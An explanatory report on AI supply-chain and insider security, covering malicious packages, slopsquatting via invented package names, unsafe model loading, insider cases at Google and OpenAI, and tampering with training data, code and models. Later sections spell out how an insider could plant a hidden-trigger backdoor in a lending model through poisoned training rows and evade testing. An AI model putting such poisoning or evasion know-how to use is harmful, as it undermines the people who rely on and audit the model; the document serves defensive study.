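Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of other people's code that a developer installs by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Installing a package takes one short command, and its code can then run with the developer's permissions. Checking the code's provenance (where it came from and who changed it) takes longer.

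Even a well-known package can be unsafe. Attackers exploited a flaw to publish malicious versions of Ultralytics, a package for image-recognition models. These versions secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how developers used public discussions on GitHub to work out what had happened. Some noticed that the package on PyPI differed from what they expected. Others found the mining program running in projects that depended on Ultralytics.

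A developer who looked up the name would have found the real project. It would have been safer to specify an exact earlier version and compare the file with a recorded checksum, a short code that changes if the file's contents change. That protects a team only if the specified version was clean, and somebody has to update the version when the project's developers repair a flaw.

Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, which makes possible a newer attack called slopsquatting. An attacker can ask an assistant many programming questions, note which recommended packages do not exist, and register one of those names with malicious code inside. The next developer who gets the same suggestion and installs the package runs the attacker's code.

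Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. An earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024 found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in Churilov's test did about as well as the commercial ones, so that gap has closed among leading models. The best commercial models, however, have barely improved. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models by registering a package under one of those names.

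Stronger models have come out since then, and Churilov did not test assistants that can look up packages before recommending them, so today's rate may well be lower.

Attackers also seem to have made little use of these names so far. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, and one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep the names away from criminals. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. These figures don't show how many developers installed a harmful package, so slopsquatting is best treated as an easy attack with few documented victims.

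Checking that a package exists is a poor defence, since the attack only works if the package exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested smaller coding models that run on a developer's own computer. A classifier flagged 179 of their 823 package suggestions as invented or suspicious, and about half of the flagged names were already on PyPI. One was "pil", which resembles the name programmers use for a popular image library whose package is called Pillow. The classifier assessed existing packages by their descriptions and other details, and at least one that it flagged was a genuine Mozilla project.

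The bank could instead let its machines install only from an internal collection of approved packages, with fixed versions and checksums. Trying to install a package with an invented name would then produce an error, even if someone had registered that name publicly. How well this works depends on how quickly the bank approves new packages. If approval takes two weeks, the data scientist may bypass the process, as she did with the shared folder.

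### Base models that bring their own code

Most teams that need a large model adapt a base model that someone else has trained. If the base model's design is unusual, its author may supply Python files that the user's computer has to run to load it. The SafeTensors format doesn't protect users from malicious code in these files, because it only stores the model's weights.

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found about 45,000 repositories on five sharing platforms with custom code that runs when a user loads a model. These repositories made up only 2–4% of models on the three largest platforms. Hugging Face's software normally does not run the code unless the user sets the "trust_remote_code" option to "True". The code then has the same access to the machine as any other program the user runs.

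Some developers misunderstand the option despite its fairly clear name. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 online discussions and found developers who thought it only gave permission to load descriptive information about the model, and others who confused it with choosing a version of the model. Many had no interest in security and only wanted to know why their model would not load. Some disliked running a stranger's code so much that they downloaded the files and edited them by hand, which avoids the option but leaves them with a private copy to maintain.

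Hugging Face was the only one of the five platforms with thorough automatic scanning, and none of them isolated the code from the rest of the user's machine. Siddiq and colleagues also ran several code-checking tools on the repositories and found a great many weaknesses, though most were minor. Their search for malware mostly turned up harmless file types. An attacker could therefore hide something in the 45,000 repositories, but the study gives no reason to think many contain an attack.

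A sensible routine for the bank would be to choose a publisher it can identify, read the extra code once and then lock its computers to that exact version. Without that lock, if an attacker later took over the trusted publisher's account and changed the files, the bank's computers could automatically download code it had never reviewed.

### Problems that developers report

All of these cases come from researchers who were looking for a particular danger. Nguyen and colleagues looked more broadly at problems that developers of open-source AI projects raised themselves. They trained a classifier to pick out discussions about security and found 312,868 on Hugging Face and GitHub. They read a sample of 753 closely and identified 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution.

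| Part of the project | Times a problem appeared | Times a solution appeared |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Ordinary software problems are the most common. Unsafe file loading, mostly through pickle, appeared 85 times. Developers complained about outdated packages with known flaws and settings that were insecure by default or that users had changed without understanding the effects. In one project, an access token had permission to change everything in the repository, so an attacker who compromised a single package in the build process could have released malicious versions of the software.

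The usual fixes were to upgrade, remove or replace the bad package, add checksums to installation scripts, or move from pickle to SafeTensors. Some developers proposed disabling pickle by default, and some ran their software under an account with fewer permissions. Developers also discussed solutions that required more work, such as running untrusted code in isolation, but few projects adopted them.

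The table overstates how many of these problems concern attackers, because Nguyen and colleagues counted anything that threatened a system's availability. The largest group, with 325 entries, consists of incompatible files, packages and settings that caused crashes or instability. A crash can matter for security, but many of these look like ordinary bugs.

It probably also understates problems with data, because a few hundred wrong labels may change a model's behavior too slightly for anyone to notice, whereas an incompatible package produces an error message that somebody complains about. The lack of solutions for data and models is more worrying. Some of those problems can be fixed by measures the table lists under software, such as stricter input checks. Even so, a developer who suspects a bad dataset has few established remedies, while one who finds a bad package can usually replace it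 the same day.

### When a good average hides a failure

A team that cannot easily inspect its data may rely on testing instead. These tests often measure only accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. A team that releases a model because its accuracy went up can miss a serious failure.

Suppose the bank tests its lending model on 10,000 old loans. The current version gets 9,480 right, or 94.8%, and the new version gets 9,500 right, or 95%. But the new version has a fault that makes it approve everyone who works for one employer. Only 20 of the test loans went to that employer's staff, and 12 of those borrowers defaulted, so the fault lowers accuracy by at most 0.12 percentage points. Small improvements elsewhere more than make up for this, so the new version looks better to the manager, even though any of the employer's staff who find out about the fault can count on being approved.

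A backdoor can be even harder to find, because it may not lower the score at all if no test loan contains the trigger, such as the invented job title.

Accuracy is also misleading when the cases that matter are rare. If 100 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, a model that never reports fraud is right 99% of the time. A second model catches 90 of the frauds and wrongly flags 495 honest applications, or 5% of them. It is right only about 95% of the time, but it is the only useful one. Still, only 90 of its 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%, so the staff who check them will spend most of their time on honest applicants.

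*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists choosing the wrong measure among ten common mistakes. Another is using the test data while still adjusting the model, for example to choose the threshold for approval, which makes the final score look better than it should. Its review of 30 papers from leading security conferences found at least three of the ten mistakes in every one. Those papers are now several years old, but security specialists wrote them, and I doubt a busy team at a bank would have done better.

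A more useful release report would show results separately for each employer, broker and branch, along with the share of defaults that the model caught. It could also list every test applicant whose result changed between the old and new versions. In the example, the sudden approvals would cluster around one employer, and somebody might ask why. But with only five applicants from an employer, a change may be due to chance. The report also can't reveal a trigger that never appears in the test data.

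### Whether safe defaults beat careful people

The best argument for safe defaults is that even careful people can't check everything. Kellas and colleagues needed expert knowledge and access to the source code to confirm that one model was harmless. The data scientist would have to do the same for every model and package, and also notice when a library had switched off a protection. Safe defaults also help colleagues who know nothing about pickle and people rushing to meet a deadline.

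The low share of pickle among new models fits this argument, but it may have other causes. Many leading models now come in SafeTensors by default. The format is also convenient because a program can read the header and load only the parts it needs, as *CryptoTensors* points out. People may have switched for convenience rather than security. If so, a safe option spreads fastest when it is also the easier one, which is encouraging for temporary notebook keys but less so for measures that slow people down.

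The objection to strict defaults is that they break existing work. When PyTorch announced its new loading default, it called the change an important security improvement that was not compatible with earlier behaviour. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models and found that 15.4% contained a model that the restricted loader would reject. Some projects switch protections off in response, as flair did. In a discussion that Nguyen and colleagues read, a developer warned that users of an image-generation program had exposed more than 1,000 copies of it to the public internet by adding a start-up option they did not understand.

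When Kellas and colleagues tried the restricted loader on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries, it rejected 95, all from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO. The objection that the loader breaks harmless models is therefore weaker than the overall failure rate suggests, since most users would lose nothing and a few groups of maintainers could fix most of the failures.

PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, analyses a library's source code to work out which functions that library's models need, and allows only those. In their test, PickleBall and the restricted loader both blocked all 84 malicious files, but PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models, while the restricted loader loaded 157. PickleBall isn't quite ready to use without manual work, because the researchers had to edit the code of five libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them.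 An attacker might also find a way to do harm with the functions it allows.

People may also trust a default too much. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws that let an attacker run code through loading methods presented as secure by their makers, including the "safe mode" of Keras, another popular library. Their survey suggests that practitioners take such names at face value. PyTorch's restricted loader has had a serious flaw too. In versions before 2.10.0, a malicious file could corrupt memory and possibly run code, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. Someone who would once have avoided a stranger's file might now load it because the setting is labelled safe. Nobody seems to have measured whether people do this. An old pickle loader with no restrictions would still be much worse.

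On balance, the evidence favours safe defaults, mainly because without them individuals have to do too much to stay safe. How people make exceptions matters nearly as much as the default. PyTorch lets a user approve one unfamiliar type and keep the other restrictions, which is much safer than turning them all off but takes more thought. A request for confirmation is a weaker safeguard than a block. According to PyTorch, its tool for fetching shared models used to run code from an unfamiliar source with only a warning, but since version 2.11 it asks first. That is an improvement, but developers who approve a coding agent's requests without reading them may well do the same here.

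The bank could handle exceptions in one place. If the data scientist needs a model that comes only as a pickle file, the platform engineer could open it on an isolated machine with no stored passwords or network connection, convert it to SafeTensors and put the result in the bank's own store. If a model can't be converted, the data scientist would have to find a substitute or run it in isolation. Either way, she would not need to switch off the protection on her own computer, where a malicious file could reach the loan records.

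## Who counts as an insider, and what insiders have taken

Safe defaults can keep a malicious file away from the loan records, but they do little about a colleague whose job is to open them. In everyday speech, an insider is anyone who works inside an organisation, which would include all five of the bank's people. Specialists in personnel security, which deals with risks from people an organisation trusts, use the word more narrowly.

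Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". Trust here means giving people access to what the organisation values, such as data, infrastructure or other staff. Insiders exploit that access, or intend to, in ways that could cause harm. The wording differs slightly in their RUSI commentary, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, where insiders exploit their access "for unauthorised purposes".

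The two versions work best together, defining an insider as someone with legitimate access who uses it, or means to use it, in unauthorised and potentially harmful ways. If the platform engineer shuts down a server for approved repairs and the scoring system fails, the engineer has done harm but is not an insider, because the bank authorised the work. The loan officer who checks football scores on a bank computer is not an insider either, because he breaks a rule but endangers nothing. A data scientist who has copied the model's weights but not yet found a buyer is already an insider, because the definition requires only potential harm.

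### Insiders, careless employees and stolen passwords

Suppose ten thousand loan files leave the bank through the data scientist's account. If she copied them to sell to a rival lender, she is a malicious insider. If she sent the contractor a link that strangers could also open, she is a careless employee. If a criminal tricked her into typing her password into a fake login page, the thief is an outsider with stolen credentials, because the bank never trusted the thief with access.

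The bank's log may not show whether she or the criminal took the files, since it records only that her account copied them. The difference matters for what the bank does next, because requiring a code from her phone at every login would stop many password thieves but not her.

Martin and Mercer define insiders more loosely. They treat intention as a matter of degree and include people who do harm unwittingly. This is hard to square with their own definition, since someone who ticks the wrong box by mistake has hardly betrayed anyone. They divide trustworthiness into benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency, which helps separate the two groups. A careless employee falls short on competence or consistency, and a malicious one on intentions or integrity. It seems clearer to keep the word "insider" for people who act on purpose, though this doesn't mean that careless people do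 less damage. Microsoft's storage link exposed 38 terabytes of data, with no sign that anyone intended it.

Pressure from outside makes some cases harder to classify. Suppose a criminal finds out that one of the contractor's employees has gambling debts and threatens to tell his family unless he copies the loan files. If the employee complies, he is an insider, because he knows he is doing wrong and uses his own access, though he is also a victim. If the criminal instead pretends to be the bank's auditor and the employee sends the files in good faith, the criminal is an outsider who has deceived him. Martin and Mercer think the most dangerous insiders are those whom a capable outside party, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs.

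They also compare insiders by how well they hide what they do, how much access they have and when they turned. Most known insiders turned after they joined, so checks on new staff would miss most of them, although this pattern covers only insiders who were caught. Martin and Mercer add that insiders typically gain more access than their role gives them. They admit that much of personnel security rests on custom and has little evidence behind it, so these patterns are best read as experienced judgement.

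The two researchers also propose treating AI agents as insiders, by replacing "person" with "entity" in the definition.

### Outside evaluators with employees' access

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic compared the six to bank examiners who work inside the bank they examine. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

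They are arguably insiders because they can see what employees see, work for another organisation, and may publish findings that embarrass their host. Martin and Mercer count damage to reputation among the harms insiders do.

But Anthropic agreed to let the six evaluators publish, so even an unwelcome, critical report is an authorised use of their access, and the definition does not cover it. An evaluator who published a passage that Anthropic had properly redacted, or copied weights for a friend, would become an insider, just as an employee would. Until then, the six are trusted people, and the company takes some risk by trusting them. The company also has six more accounts whose passwords an outsider could steal. Whether independent scrutiny justifies these risks is a separate question from whether the evaluators are insiders.

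### Three researchers and a disputed rule

The definition is much harder to apply when people disagree about what the organisation authorised. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

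The three dispute this, and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

On OpenAI's account, the researchers had legitimate access to sensitive information and used it in a way that company policy did not allow. That nearly fits the definition of an insider, and the company's phrase "breach of trust" is close to Martin and Mercer's wording. A company can't leave each employee to decide which secrets to share, because even a well-meant message can expose something the sender did not think about. On Korbak's account, the job authorised the contact, so the only dispute is about how it was handled, and doing a job in a way a manager dislikes does not make someone an insider.

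The public evidence does not settle which account is right, but the case does reveal a weakness in the definition. The employer decides what counts as authorised, so it could write its rules broadly and then describe a critic as a security threat. Martin and Mercer include leaking among the things insiders do, without separating a leak to a competitor from a warning to a regulator. For security, it would help to ask what information went to whom and what the recipient could do with it. Those facts are still disputed here, so the three do not belong on a list of known insiders.

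### A supplier that can change its own product

The US government has applied similar reasoning to a whole company. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 an appeals court upheld the designation two to one, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

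A customer has some reason to worry about this, because the vendor trains the model and can change how it behaves, while the customer sees only the results. The fictional bank is in the same position with its rented assistant. A vendor that disagrees with its customer about proper uses might act on that disagreement, and a military customer could find out when the consequences would be serious.

On the other side, the definition requires a person to misuse their access or intend to, and merely being able to misuse it does not meet that requirement. Every vendor of a language model can influence it, so the argument, taken alone, would count against all of them. Anthropic also stated its conditions openly, which looks more like bargaining than betrayal. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for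 the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Martin and Mercer define insider risk as the security risk that comes from trusting someone, and that risk exists before anybody does anything wrong. A supplier can therefore present insider risk without being an insider. This is a good reason for a customer to limit its dependence on any single model, but a much weaker reason to single out one supplier unless there is also evidence of that supplier's intentions.

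### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company happened at Google and was clearly unauthorised. Most public information about the method comes from the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which contains prosecutors' allegations. A jury later convicted a Google engineer of the theft, but the verdict does not confirm every detail in the indictment.

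Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software that helps graphics chips run machine-learning jobs efficiently in the company's data centres. Google restricted its confidential documents about those data centres to employees who needed them for their work, including Ding. He had signed a confidentiality agreement, and Google trained all its staff to protect trade secrets. It also logged file transfers, and its security team received an alert if someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another.

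On 21 May 2022, according to the indictment, Ding began to move files out. He did it in three steps:

1. He copied the contents of Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop.
2. He turned the notes into PDF files.
3. He uploaded the PDFs from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account.

Prosecutors say this helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because a new PDF no longer looked like the original document. He continued for almost a year and uploaded more than 1,000 files.

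Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China and took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for running large clusters of AI chips. A Zhisuan document mentioned experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

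Google first noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave Google. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted everything, but he did not mention the earlier uploads. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned on 26 December.

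Three days later Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It cut off his access and searched his past activity. It found the uploads only then, although its log had recorded them since they began 19 months earlier. Investigators also watched security footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office door on three days when Ding was in China.

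That colleague is hard to classify. Ding had asked for the favour so that he would seem to be at work. The colleague deliberately misused access to the building, and the result could have been harmful, so the act fits the wording of the definition. But nothing in the indictment suggests that the colleague knew about the files. Helping a friend hide a long trip is a foolish breach of the rules, and most people would hesitate to call it betrayal. Someone who only partly understands what they are helping with falls between the careless employee and the insider.

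### The verdict, the acquittal and the sentence

After a trial in San Francisco in January 2026, a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

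The same announcement reports the theft of more than 2,000 pages. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. The smaller figure probably counts only the pages that contained trade secrets. The trade secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

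According to the US Department of Justice, Ding downloaded the files from his personal cloud account to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He had already sworn in a statement that he no longer had them. Google could not have prevented the download by closing his work account, because the copies were already in his personal one.

Ding's lawyers did not deny that he had copied documents. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," one lawyer told the jury, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). That may well be true, and it is relevant to how much damage he did. But it does little to show that he was not an insider, since he had taken the files without permission while setting up a company in the same field.

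The espionage counts failed because of timing. Prosecutors had told the jury that the theft ran from May 2022 to April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October 2023. Judge Vince Chhabria said at a hearing that it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did months later. Prosecutors replied that he could have had the plan from the beginning, and that the download in December 2023 was part of the same scheme. Chhabria answered that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

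On 20 August 2026 the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but let the trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). His ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). If anything, that makes the case more worrying for companies. Ding was disorganised and used a note-taking application, yet he went undiscovered for a year and a half at a company that logged his transfers. A better-organised thief advised by a foreign intelligence service might have left the company before anyone investigated.

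Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day, plus two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine of $2,500. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the same prison term and restitution but a fine of $25,000.

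Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies and investment entities connected to him. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists Zhisuan among them and reports that MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm, had given it seed money. The Chinese government objected strongly, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

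### The recording device at OpenAI

A newer case has led to a criminal charge but no verdict yet, so all claims about the suspect's role are still allegations. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI fires Saudi employee accused of planting a bug*, says it was plugged into the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper. The device encrypted its recordings, and OpenAI could not tell what it had picked up.

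Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked on one of OpenAI's product teams since July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications. OpenAI has dismissed him.

The prosecutors' evidence is circumstantial, and Alfozan's lawyers have not yet answered it at trial. Cameras showed him near the room and entering it more than once before the device was found, although he had no permission to be there. He had used an internal tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat. Somebody had used an account linked to his wife to ask a chatbot how to install a recorder and reach it remotely. After the arrest, company officials found a second, identical device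 in his bag.

On 19 October a judge ordered the former OpenAI engineer held without bail as a flight risk. Prosecutors had cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). They also allege that his wife and baby son flew to Saudi Arabia that month on tickets bought by a Saudi military official (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). His lawyers had asked for his release, and one spoke about the hopes that had brought him to the country (Combs, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'*, 2026). A bail decision concerns whether a defendant will return to court and is not a finding of guilt.

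If the allegations are true, Alfozan used the building access and search tool that his job gave him to get at conversations it did not entitle him to hear. That would make him an insider who reached well beyond his own access, as Martin and Mercer would expect. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. It said this within two weeks of finding the device, and it has an interest in reassuring customers, so the statement should count as an early finding.

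### How much OpenAI's staff could read

Some former employees were not surprised by the news. In November, Reuters spoke to five people familiar with OpenAI's security practices for a story that AsiaOne carried as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They said that staff had been raising concerns with senior managers and the board since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about speed.

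Their main complaint was that too many people could read too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack, a workplace messaging service. The repository's size and disorder may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search through that much material for them.

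According to allegations in a court filing, for example, Alfozan used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Before such tools, a product engineer would have had to ask a colleague for this information, and the colleague might have wondered why he wanted it.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and the shared repository contains neither the weights nor other critical details of its models. OpenAI and one of the five also said the company had since restricted access to sensitive research. The accounts conflict less than they seem to because the former staff were mostly describing earlier years, while the company was describing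 the present. Outsiders cannot check either account, and the five are anonymous.

### Why weights, code and know-how differ

OpenAI's reply depends on a distinction between the weights and everything else. Ding took no weights either, as far as the charges show, but he did take documents about how to build and run the machines that produce them. How much a company loses depends a good deal on whether an insider takes the weights or something else.

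Weights are the most complete thing to steal, because they contain the result of all the training. A thief who has them can run the model without knowing how it was made, and can retrain it to remove its developer's limits. The developer cannot withdraw the copy. But the weights of a large model are bulky. One trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which would take about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Ding's 14,000 pages, at roughly 3,000 characters a page, come to about 42 megabytes of plain text, which would take under four seconds on the same connection. His method of pasting things into notes would not have worked for weights.

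Size protects only large models. The bank's lending model might take up a few megabytes, and the data scientist could email it to herself.

A thief also needs hardware to run the weights. A terabyte of weights requires many specialised chips, which a government or a big company can get but most individuals cannot. If the model has an unusual design, the thief needs its code as well. Even the small lending model might expect 240 numbers in a fixed order, with income 12th and in thousands. A rival lender that used the weights without knowing this would get nonsense. Stolen weights also stay as they were when they were taken, while the company that lost them may have a better model within months.

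Code is small and easy to copy, and many people at a company need to read it, which worried OpenAI's former staff. It is often less useful outside the company. Google's cluster software manages Google's own chips and machines, so a start-up without them would have to rewrite much of it. The start-up could still learn which approaches had worked and avoid some expensive mistakes. Attackers can also find flaws in the code to exploit later. AI agents have made stolen code more valuable because they can explain a tangled repository or adapt it to different machines.

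Know-how is the understanding of what works, what fails and why. Some of it is written down, as in the documents Ding copied, and the rest is in people's heads. The bank's data scientist knows that scan dates once ruined a model and that one credit agency's records are unreliable. She could mention both to a new employer in conversation, and no log would record it. The law generally lets people take their skills to a new job but not their old employer's secrets, and it can be very hard to tell whether a remembered fact is part of a person's skill or a secret.

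Know-how also stays useful longer than weights, because it helps with later models too. But it is difficult to use without the right people and equipment. Ding told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. He was promoting himself, so the number deserves little trust. But the pitch makes sense only if the investors thought that documents would not be enough without an engineer who understood them.

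A recorder in a conference room picks up a mixture of all this, along with plans and business deals that aren't in any repository. Most of it goes out of date quickly, but a single remark about which research direction has failed could save a competitor months of work, and the company that was recorded might never learn that anyone had heard it.

These differences may explain why neither public case includes a charge of stealing weights. Ding copied documents, and Alfozan is accused of trying to record conversations. Companies may guard weights better, or documents and conversations may be easier to get. Someone may also have copied weights without being caught. Martin and Mercer wrote in their RUSI commentary that the best insiders may never be found. Two cases are far too few to show what other insiders have taken.

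## Insiders who alter data, models or instructions

Ding copied Google's documents without changing the originals. An insider can also alter a system that the organisation goes on using. If someone changes the bank's lending model, the bank may lend to the wrong people for years without knowing why, whereas a stolen copy of the model helps a rival but leaves the bank's own scores sound.

An insider can change training data, code, the model file, or the standing instructions of a deployed language model, often called its system prompt.

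| Target | Access needed | What changes, and when | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels or rows | Permission to edit stored data, or a job supplying labels | What the next model learns | Differences from the source records; an edit log, if the bank keeps one |
| Training or scoring code | Permission to edit the program that trains or runs the model | Training code affects the next model; scoring code affects decisions at once | A dated change in the code's history |
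| Model file | Permission to write to the model store | Decisions, once the system loads the new file | A changed checksum, if somebody recorded the old one |
| Standing instructions | Access to the assistant's settings | Every later answer | Readable text, and odd answers that users may notice |

The labelling contractor can alter the data with only the access its normal job requires. Suppose 400 of the bank's 100,000 training loans went to one employer's staff, and 60 of those borrowers defaulted. If someone at the contractor marks all 60 as repaid, the next model learns that this employer's staff never default, when the true rate is 15%. The old loan files still show the defaults, but someone has to reread them to find the false labels. If the bank rereads 1,000 files at random, there is about a 55% chance (0.99 to the power of 60) that it picks none of the 60. Even if it picks one, the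 wrong label would look like an accident, because a contractor that mislabels 1% of files by mistake would leave about ten errors in the same sample.

An insider can hide a change from anyone who checks the data by making it in code. The data scientist could add a line to the training program that flips the 60 labels as it loads them, so the stored labels stay correct. Version control, which records each change to a program with its author and date, would show the line unless she trained the model from a private copy of the program.

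Someone with write access to the model store could edit the model file or replace it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think crude damage to a large model is fairly easy to spot, because zeroed weights are obvious and random noise sharply increases the model's errors compared with copies the developer saved during training. They worry more about somebody training a poisoned model separately and swapping it in. A checksum would reveal the swap unless the same person could also change the recorded checksum.

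Changing the assistant's standing instructions takes no knowledge of machine learning. The bank's operator could tell the assistant to describe every payslip from a certain broker as verified, and the loan officer would see only a summary that presents them as verified.

### A hidden rule for an impossible applicant

In a 2019 O'Reilly post, *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, Patrick Hall described how an insider might rig a lending model. Hall is a machine-learning practitioner who says he is not a security expert, and he offered the post to start a discussion.

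In one of Hall's examples, which he calls a watermark attack, an employee changes the scoring code so that it recognises an applicant aged 0 who has lived at the same address for 99 years. No real applicant fits that description, so nobody triggers the rule by accident. The employee or a friend then enters those values and gets a favourable result.

An insider could also teach the model this rule through its training data, where nobody can read it as a line of code. Suppose the data scientist alters 200 of the 100,000 training loans, or 0.2%. In each she sets the age to 0 and the years at the address to 99, and marks the loan as repaid. The bank's model uses decision trees, which sort loans into groups by asking yes-or-no questions. It could learn the rule like this:

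1. During training, the algorithm tries out questions that might separate good loans from bad ones, such as whether the applicant is under 25.
2. A question about a very low age puts the 200 altered loans in a group of their own, and every loan in that group says "repaid".
3. None of the other 99,800 loans has these values, so nothing in the data contradicts the rule.
4. A later applicant who enters 0 and 99 falls into the same group and gets an excellent score.

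Testing would barely reveal the tampering. Suppose the untouched model got 95% of 10,000 unaltered test loans right, or 9,500. None of those loans has the impossible values, and the altered model lost the true details of only 0.2% of its training examples, so its score would probably differ by only a few loans. If she altered the data before the bank set aside its test loans, about 20 of the 10,000 would also contain the trigger. The altered model would get those 20 right, along with 95% of the other 9,980, for a total of about 9,501, slightly more than the untouched model.

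This works better on some models than on others. If the bank required every group in a tree to have at least 500 loans, the 200 altered loans would share a group with at least 300 unaltered ones, which would weaken the rule. A linear formula gives age a single weight that applies to everyone, so 200 extreme values might shift ordinary applicants' scores and attract attention.

Impossible values are also easy to catch. A form that rejects applicants under 18, the kind of limit Hall recommends, would block the trigger, and one search of the training data would find all 200 rows. A more careful insider would choose values that are possible but very rare, such as an odd job title combined with an unusual loan amount.

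### Checks that might catch it

Hall suggests scoring the model on the firm's employees, consultants and contractors and looking for unusually favourable results. This takes little work and covers the people who had the opportunity to tamper. The bank would need to compare its staff with outsiders on similar incomes, since people with steady jobs ought to score well. The check could catch someone who altered labels to favour people like themselves. But it would miss the hidden rule, because the data scientist's staff record gives her real age, and any change she made for a friend outside the bank.

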